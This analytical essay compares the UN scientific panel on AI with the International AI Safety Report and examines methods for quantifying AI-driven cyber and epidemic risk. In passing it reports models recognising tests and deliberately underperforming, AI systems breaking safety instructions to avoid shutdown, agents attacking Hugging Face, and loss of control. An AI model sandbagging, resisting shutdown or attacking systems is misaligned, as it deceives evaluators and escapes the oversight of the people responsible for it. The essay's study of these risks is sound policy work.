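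## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN's member states set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) without the line-by-line government approval used by the IPCC, which two UN bodies founded. Governments appoint the UN Panel's members, who then publish their findings without submitting the text to any government.

### Mandate and members

An advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the panel, and member states committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may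 add thematic briefs. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their remit. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which the UN Panel presents its report to governments.

This mandate is broader than the Report's, which leaves out the benefits of AI.

Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did so in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, weighing expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and eight from Africa. The countries listed are presumably nationalities, so they do not show how many members work in Africa,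 but the January 2025 edition of the Report had no writers at African institutions.

### The vote

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

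The American delegate called the UN Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. By contrast, the United States never gave a public reason for declining to back the Report that same month. The UN Panel had not yet published anything, so the objection was to the institution. That fits the guess that Washington dislikes international assessments of AI whatever they contain, although a government can object to the UN without objecting to a report with a British Secretariat. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the UN Panel despite the US objection.

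Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. The rules only partly address such complaints. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not disqualify anyone for a declared interest. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member has a conflict or what the UN did about it. An article in Tech Policy Press argued in July that the UN Panel's first report did not establish its independence.

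Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The UK government had done this for the Report two years earlier. In their first report, the members say how many meetings they held but do not explain how they settled disagreements.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The British government chose Bengio to chair the Report, whereas at the UN the members elected him and he shares the role.

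### The preliminary report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations University provided drafting staff, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help. The members mention no outside review before publication and leave wider consultation for later.

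The findings cover seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to the report's page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. One reason is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Another is that some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do worse on it.

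The members are just as concerned about who controls AI and who benefits from it. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The UN Panel argues that a country with access to such models also needs people, data and institutions to use them well.

An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much the design of a tool matters. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but the hints reduced this harm.

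The most striking example concerns Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and described the antibiotics in a drip to a patient as insecticides. The February 2026 edition of the Report gives a figure for AI models' poor knowledge of Ethiopian culture but has no section on how such gaps affect patients, so the UN Panel's breadth clearly adds something here.

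### Broad consensus without a scale

According to the disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. They do not use calibrated language, record how many of them accepted any finding, or include notes of dissent.

Words such as "may" therefore cover a wide range of probabilities. The members write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they give no probability or time period. They also write that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. A scientist could accept that sentence whether they put the chance of a serious violation at one in a million or at 50%.

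The members state their uncertainty most clearly in a list of seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. On biological and chemical weapons, they write that studies show AI lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. An IPCC author would similarly distinguish the direction of the change from its size, and would add a level of confidence.

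The UN Panel cites differing estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra workers and capital do not explain) at under 1% over ten years. In a large survey of economists and other experts, the median estimate for the United States was about 1.2% a year by 2030, which would add up to about 6% in five years. However, the panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution in the main text and as total productivity growth in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the figure includes growth that would have happened without AI, and the two estimates are much closer than they appear.

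The wording also varies between passages. One section presents it as documented that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, but a later box reports that experts disagree about whether AI-enabled interference explains the recent cases. The summary states that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down, but the main text does not mention the laboratory setting. The summary claims that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the main text gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

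Outside reviewers catch slips like these. The slips do not undermine the main findings, but they make it risky for an official to quote from the summary alone.

The co-chairs used stronger language in the press release than the report does. Xinhua quotes Ressa as warning that humanity "will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises if the present trajectory continues. The report says only that the gains depend on policy and investment.

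### A shared finding

Both assessments describe the evidence dilemma, but with different emphasis. The Report warns against both hasty rules and delay. The UN Panel notes that early decisions lack scientific grounding but emphasizes the danger that evidence will arrive too late. A minister who read only the UN version would have less reason to worry about hasty regulation.

The panel's agreement with the Report is also weaker support than it appears, because the members cite the Report's February 2026 edition as their source for the dilemma and Bengio leads both projects. The reference list includes that edition twice, as numbers 10 and 21, which makes one source look like two.

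The two texts can diverge, for example on loss of control. According to the 2026 edition of the Report, current systems lack the capabilities for it. The UN Panel writes that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as people give them more autonomy, and that present oversight cannot manage it. The Panel does not define loss of control, while the Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four days after the Geneva dialogue ended. An official could reasonably call that a loss of control in the UN Panel's sense but not in the Report's.

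### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states could take part. Delegations had only two full working days between the publication of the preliminary report and the meeting. The UN offered the summary in its six official languages but the full text only in English and French. Delegates could still question panel members, since the UN expected more than 30 of the 40 to attend.

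Mila, the institute Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs described the document as a common baseline for governments everywhere. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their work. Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued that governments need independent science they can trust as a starting point, and warned them against competing to have the weakest rules. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

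The European statement supports having a body like the UN Panel, but it is not evidence that the findings changed anyone's position. In the account by Tanner and colleagues, no government bases an argument on a particular finding. That is unsurprising after two working days, and governments may still use the findings at home. Participants in a Brookings discussion later that month, who were not speaking for the delegations in Geneva, disagreed about the meeting's value. Some thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as helping poorer countries build capacity. Others found the talks abstract.

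Governments showed what they wanted from the UN Panel at the vote in February. China asked the Panel's members to treat capacity-building as a core issue, Iran called for developing countries' voices to be heard, and the British delegate spoke mainly about trust and scientific rigour. The mandate is wide enough for members to give all of them something, but 40 people working part-time cannot examine everything in depth.

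The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the UN Panel's next annual report is supposed to inform it. In the meantime, the members plan thematic briefs. Likely subjects include AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact later in 2027.

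At that review the General Assembly may decide whether the UN Panel and the Dialogue continue. Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution schedules no Dialogue after the one in New York. The UN Panel could therefore have members and a mandate to write reports but no meeting at which to present them.

### One assessment or two

The UN says in its FAQ that the UN Panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The FAQ does not mention the Report, which by July 2026 comprised two full editions, an interim version and two Key Updates. The UN Panel's preliminary report discusses all eight risks in the Report's 2026 edition, some in only a few sentences.

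| | The Report, February 2026 edition | UN Panel, preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Over 30 writers | 40 members, with drafting staff |
| Who chose them | The Chair | The Secretary-General, with a vote of the General Assembly |
| Governments' role in the text | Nominees from 29 countries commented on drafts | None |
| Subject | Eight emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
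| Time from first planning to publication | About a year | About four months |
| Length | 220 pages | 46 pages before the references |

Despite its broad membership, the UN Panel was quicker than the Report, partly because it published a shorter text and left outside consultation for later. This made its text less thorough and less consistent. For example, biological weapons have a full section in the 2026 edition of the Report, but only one paragraph in the UN Panel's list of evidence gaps and a passing mention elsewhere.

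The case for a single assessment is strongest for small ministries. An official with little time would rather read one report than reconcile two, particularly where they differ. The 2026 edition of the Report starts from half-hour tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success, assumes that task length doubles every seven months, and projects eight-hour tasks in about March 2028. The UN Panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months, and a four-month doubling time would move that date to about March 2027. Neither date is unreasonable, but a government that wanted more time could choose the later one. A merged report would also let scarce specialists review one text instead of two.

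But with two reports, one could continue if governments stopped funding the other or deadlocked over it. The Report depends on continued British support, and the UN Panel's future depends on a decision in 2027. Two groups might also catch each other's mistakes, as Oppenheimer and colleagues hoped when they suggested competing teams for climate research.

Bengio's double role weakens that second advantage. If he is wrong about how quickly AI will improve, he may carry the error into both texts, and a government that thinks him alarmist can dismiss both at once. However, he has less power at the UN, where he is one of 40 members, than as the Report's Chair, who has the final decision on wording. The preliminary report's attention to languages, journalism and children suggests that the other members had a good deal of influence. He can also tell each group what the other is planning, which should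 reduce accidental duplication. To keep the benefit of two teams, someone with no role in the Report could write the UN Panel's passages on loss of control and the pace of progress.

### Proposals from Carnegie and Oxford

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues, researchers at Carnegie and Oxford, proposed two reports that would have used different methods to make up for each other's weaknesses. Governments would be closely involved in the UN report, which would win it wide acceptance, while independent scientists could write the other without waiting for governments to agree.

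There are now two reports, but without this division. Experts write both, no government approves either, and both are supposed to appear every year. They still differ in scope, and the difference grew in February 2026, when the International AI Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias and the environment. The panel's preliminary report covers those two subjects, though on the environment it mainly lists the harms and notes that nobody measures them in a standard way.

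The rejected alternative would have given governments substantial influence over the UN text. In April 2025, while diplomats were negotiating the resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended an Advisory Council of 40 member states and a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The experts, who could have no current ties to government or industry, would draft the annual report. The council could then change any passage by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the whole text by consensus if possible or by two-thirds if not. Any state could add a dissenting footnote.

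With 40 states voting, 27 could rewrite a passage and 14 could block the change. This would avoid the IPCC's main problem, which is that a small group of governments can hold up the text indefinitely. Morse and colleagues argued that AI moves too quickly for a consensus rule and that governments would take more notice of a report they had approved. They compared the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties.

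A large majority can be wrong about science. Suppose the experts put the chance of some harm at 5%, and 27 governments with young AI industries amended it to 0.5%. The new figure would have political support but no calculation behind it, and the experts would have to put their disagreement in a footnote. A two-thirds vote is a reasonable way to choose which subjects a report covers or which definitions it uses, because those are partly political choices. Morse and colleagues also wanted a working group on capabilities and risks to produce an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds. This would have been useful whoever approved the final text.

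The General Assembly kept the number of seats at 40 but gave them to individuals instead of states. According to the FAQ, the UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the Secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

### A permanent home for the Report

The UK government said in 2025 that it would provide the Report's Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". No agreement appears to have been announced by early October 2026. Most of the Secretariat's staff still worked at the UK AI Security Institute when the February edition came out.

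The UN Panel makes it harder to choose a home for the Report, because the UN is now both a possible host and the publisher of a similar report. The UN could offer a base that does not belong to one government, along with links to the many countries that nominate nobody to the Advisory Panel. But the United States voted against the UN Panel's membership and is more likely to return to a report outside the UN. UN funding is also less secure than it might seem. The General Assembly asked for the UN Panel's staff support "within existing resources" and relies on voluntary contributions for the rest, so a second report would compete for the same donors.

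Pouget and colleagues' advice to keep the British arrangement until a replacement was ready has proved sound. The participating countries also have a practical reason to keep it until after the 2027 review, because they do not yet know whether the UN Panel will continue after that.

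## What a common method for estimating risk would need

Neither the Report nor the UN Panel's preliminary report gives the probability of a catastrophe. If governments wanted to estimate one together, they would first have to agree on a method. A useful test question is how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, because researchers have already asked experts a very similar question.

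### The parts of the method

The states would first need to define the harm and the period. The epidemic question does both, although it does not specify whether a laboratory accident counts. Legislators already write such definitions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

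They would also need a baseline, the probability of the harm without AI, to work out how much AI adds. Researchers call this added risk uplift.

A causal model lists the steps from an AI capability to the harm and shows which steps depend on which. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a coherent scenario of this kind as a prerequisite for sound numerical estimates. The states would then have to agree on the inputs to the model, down to the version of each test. A new version can change the result, as happened with METR's time horizons.

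A common method would need a rule for combining expert judgements, because the choice of rule can change the estimate more than the evidence does. If three experts put the chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.3% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.8%. Two states that consulted the same three experts could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of about six.

Finally, the states would need a way to state uncertainty, such as a range with a fixed meaning.

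| Part of a common method | What the Report provides |
|---|---|
| Defined harm and period | Partly supplied: it names and describes eight risks, but sets no size of harm and no period |
| Baseline without AI | Lacking: it discusses what holds attackers back, without yearly rates of harm |
| Causal model | Partly supplied: it describes in words how some harms could come about |
| Agreed inputs | Supplied for much of what AI can do, lacking for attackers and defences |
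| Rule for combining expert judgements | Lacking: the Chair decides the wording |
| Way to state uncertainty | Partly supplied: it describes gaps in the evidence and gives forecasts of capabilities, but has no calibrated language |

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has come closest to building all six parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to hacking. Malcolm Murray, the first author of both papers, led a chapter of the Report's February 2026 edition.

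The procedure has six steps. The team began by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for hacking allowed 560 combinations, and they selected nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They then modeled each scenario using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly loss in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, and estimated the chance of completing each stage, assuming the attacker had completed the one before.

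As an invented example of how the factors combine, suppose 100 gangs each attack ten firms a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attacks per gang to 12, the success rate to 7% and the damage per success to $220,000, the expected loss more than doubles, to about $22 million a year, even though no factor has risen by more than 40%.

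For the baseline, the team used police and government statistics, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To check whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one test with one reviewer.

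The team then chose two sets of hacking tasks as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench has 40 problems of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that system. It invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. For a scenario about ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers online and then revised them.

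The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them. Each run used only one expert's figures, so the final range reflects the disagreement between experts instead of averaging it out.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose most. None of the four factors explained the increase across all scenarios. The results describe AI before the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The models estimated a further rise once AI could solve the hardest tasks in both sets.

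These results are weaker than they look, because the nine experts worked on only one scenario, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. When the team compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The eight simulated scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

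The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the expected loss were espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few enormous losses. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the procedure, which readers can tell only because the team published the steps.

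Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but argue that publishing them helps experts find exactly where they disagree. The numbers can be unreliable. For example, one of their own experts gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Different panels can also give different answers to the same questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares experts simulated by language models with two human panels that SaferAI consulted. GPT-5.1's estimates typically differed from the first human panel's by 5 percentage points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1 gave higher risk estimates but ranked the tasks in the same order. If states each convened their own panel, they should expect their figures to differ even with identical instructions.

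### The survey on epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They gave one forecast for 2028 as they expected it to be, and others that each assumed AI had reached one of 13 capabilities.

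The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several virologist teams on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first would require companies to keep their models' internal parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions). The second would require large economies to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

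A government could use these answers more easily than anything in the Report on the same subject, because they concern a defined harm in a defined year and show what a policy might achieve. But they do not provide a causal model, because each expert went directly from a capability to a probability using their own reasoning.

Most of the survey's participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's answers imply that the median expert's risk estimate should then have been 1.5%.

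A later survey found nothing like that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. The participants and the definition differed slightly between the surveys, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But the gap suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical capability are a poor guide to what they will believe when it arrives, perhaps because they imagine it arriving in a more dangerous world.

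Participants in the later survey also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spans a factor of 200.

### From a laboratory trial to a yearly risk

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading language models without some of the usual safety filters.

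Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

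So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a moderate effect. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues therefore decided to pool the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, though the estimated probability that it helps is about 85%.

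Suppose a ministry takes 0.3% as its yearly baseline for a human-caused epidemic and multiplies it by the trial's result:

- Central estimate: 0.3% × 1.4 = 0.42%
- Low end: 0.3% × 0.74 = 0.22%
- High end: 0.3% × 2.62 = 0.79%

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not an estimate of the risk from AI, because it treats success at a laboratory task as success at causing an epidemic. An epidemic would require someone who wants to cause one, obtains the materials, completes every stage of the work, and produces something that spreads despite the public health response. The trial tested a few of these stages. Better odds at one stage may make little difference if nearly everyone fails at another.

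The calculation also applies the novices' uplift to everyone. Parry and colleagues count accidents as human-caused, but the risk of an accident in a professional laboratory depends little on whether an undergraduate can follow a chatbot's instructions. If novices account for a tenth of the 0.3%, only that 0.03% should be multiplied by 1.4, which brings the total to 0.312%.

Other errors could make the figure too low. If an attacker had to complete three independent tasks and AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. AI might also persuade more people to try, which a trial with recruited participants cannot measure. The models also date from mid-2025, while a ministry in late 2026 would want to know about current ones.

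Forecasters who considered these links expected AI to increase the risk of an epidemic by a smaller factor than it increased success in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the group with AI succeeded and 5% of the group without it did. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little over twofold, compared with the fivefold uplift in the laboratory. If smaller uplifts shrank in the same proportion, a factor of 1.4 would become about 1.2, and the ministry's estimate would be 0.36%.

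The forecasters lowered their estimates after learning the trial's real results. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, whereas the multiplication above raises it. They had expected 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with it to succeed, so their 0.3%, a forecast for a world with AI, presumably already included much of its help. A ministry that multiplied it by 1.4 would count some of that help twice, because the method needs a baseline for a world without AI.

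### Two states with the same method

Suppose two states agree on the definition of the epidemic, the causal model and an uplift of 1.4, but each supplies its own baseline. The first thinks few groups have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic, and chooses 0.05% a year. The second chooses 1%, because its intelligence service knows of groups the first has never heard of. Both figures are within the middle half of the survey's answers.

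The two states estimate the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.07% and 1.4%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, those estimates imply an average of 70 deaths a year for the first state and 1,400 for the second, so the second would reasonably spend far more on precautions.

The two states still disagree after using the same method, but they know that the whole difference comes from the baseline. They can discuss why one of them expects 20 times as many epidemics as the other instead of arguing about AI. If the second state had counted laboratory accidents and the first had not, they could resolve that in a meeting, but a disagreement over secret intelligence would be harder to resolve.

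They should also worry less about the uncertainty in the trial. Its interval spans a factor of about 3.5, compared with 200 for the baseline. A larger trial would narrow only the trial's interval.

### Why assessments might grow into a method

Supporters of a common method can argue that repeated assessments help states develop one, because states that have read the same definition of loss of control in several editions will find it easier to agree on how to measure it. Some laws and forums have apparently already adopted the Report's three groups of risk, and a shared vocabulary usually begins this way.

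Trust may build in the same way. An official who has commented on two editions knows the people who write them and has seen how they treat objections. Some of the people who build the methods already work on the Report. Murray is a chapter lead, and Bengio and colleagues list Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

An assessment can also direct researchers to missing evidence. The January 2025 edition noted that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help. Hong and colleagues published one a year later, citing the 2026 edition on how little researchers had studied the question. The Report probably did not cause the trial, but it had identified the right gap, and a later edition can now include the results.

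There is some evidence that a shared finding narrows disagreement. In the second survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasts of an outbreak covered a notably smaller range than in the first. By then, participants had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

The main weakness of the argument is that nothing in the process requires a common method. The Report's two full editions give no probability for any catastrophe, and a third could also omit them. The climate precedent suggests that such a method needs its own mandate, since governments got common rules for counting emissions from a separate IPCC task force, not from the IPCC's assessments.

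### Objections to a common method

The most serious objection is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a model cannot be shown to be valid until someone compares it with outcomes, and that these are the outcomes the model is meant to prevent. Several of these researchers work at SaferAI, so they are not hostile to such models.

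They reply that researchers can test the pieces of an estimate. The laboratory trial tested one step in a chain and also showed how accurate the forecasters were. Superforecasters had predicted that 8% of novices would succeed without AI and 16% with it, while virologists had predicted 30% and 40%. Both groups guessed too high, but the virologists' error was much larger, so a state might give their next estimates less weight. Researchers can also vary one input at a time to learn which ones matter. In 1975, the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from the failure rates of parts, rather than from a record of catastrophes. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers can list a reactor's parts, but nobody has listed all the ways people can use a general-purpose AI system.

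The reply is weakest for loss of control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this risk has no baseline, since nobody can lose control of AI in a world without AI. An estimate would have to rest almost entirely on judgements like those of the two imaginary ministries that worked from the January 2025 edition, which put the risk at 1.9% and about 23%.

Secrecy is a more practical problem, since intelligence services and companies hold much of the best information. The workshop's participants suggested sharing the structure of a risk model widely and its sensitive numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They also cited NASA's aviation reporting system, which companies wanted because they hesitated to report safety problems directly to their regulator. If the structure were shared, a state could put secret figures into the model and publish only the result. Other states would know how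 it had calculated the result but would have to trust the figures, which a state could choose to get the answer it wanted.

Models that recognise tests could distort the inputs to a risk estimate. If a model deliberately does badly on a hacking test, every state that relies on the test will underestimate the risk by the same amount, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the estimate. One remedy is to replace the single score with a range of possible capabilities, which SaferAI's risk models accept as input. A state that saw a 20% chance that a model was hiding an uplift of 5 behind a measured uplift of 1.4 could use the weighted average, about 2.1. Evidence from long trials with people should also help, because a student's questions over eight weeks probably resemble ordinary use more than a benchmark does.

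The same suspicion applies to simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the dangers of AI systems. Governments might understandably reject such estimates even if they were accurate.

The Report could estimate probabilities and remain neutral on policy, because estimating a risk doesn't require deciding whether it is acceptable. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails and leave the choice of limit to regulators. Choosing which harms to assess is also political, but governments could do that before the scientists start.

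The harder constraint is the founding rule that the Report should summarise existing research and produce no new material. Asking experts for new probability estimates would break that rule, but another body could survey them and the Report could summarise the results, as it did with the OECD's scenarios.

The last objection is false precision. A figure of 0.42% looks like a measurement, and a minister may remember it long after forgetting the range. More detail in the model can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be related, while one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that none are related, which can greatly change the estimate. If attackers have an independent 50% chance of passing each of five stages, about 3% complete the attack. If the half who pass the first stage are skilled enough to pass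 all the others, 50% complete it. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking about each stage on the assumption that the attacker has passed the previous one.

The usual answer is to publish ranges and say what they leave out. The ministry's range of 0.22% to 0.79% covers only the uncertainty in the trial. If the ministry fixed the uplift at 1.4 and let only the baseline vary, across the middle half of the forecasters' answers, the range would be 0.007% to 1.4%. That range better reflects the uncertainty but is nearly useless for setting a budget. It also shows that a better baseline would be worth paying for.

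The workshop's participants also favoured several models over a single one. SaferAI follows individual attacks from start to finish, while a rival design by Jackson and others represents attackers, AI and defences as one connected system. Governments could have more confidence in the two models if they gave similar answers, and a difference would show which assumption mattered. The participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would compare independently built models, but expected companies and governments to press it for low estimates.

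### Agreed inputs without an agreed number

States could adopt most of the method without endorsing a shared probability estimate. They would agree on the definition of the harm, the steps in the causal model, and a table of inputs with their ranges and dates. Each state would add its own baseline, or its own estimate of any input it disputed, and publish the result next to the others. No government would have to accept a figure it considered alarmist or complacent, and readers could see how each government arrived at its own.

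Agreement on the proportion by which a measure reduces risk would often be enough for a joint decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the safeguards cut the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The two states whose baselines differed by a factor of 20 could both accept that reduction of about two-thirds, and so agree that the safeguards are more effective than a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth. They could still disagree about how much to spend. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different totals but rank the options in the same order.

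The states could also agree in advance on how much new evidence should change their risk estimates. Parry and colleagues have begun a table that could help. Their median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded at the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The forecasters expect about 7% of novices to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% by 2030. Governments that had accepted the table, or written their own versions, could fund the repeat together, and each would know before the results came in how much it had promised to change its estimate in response.
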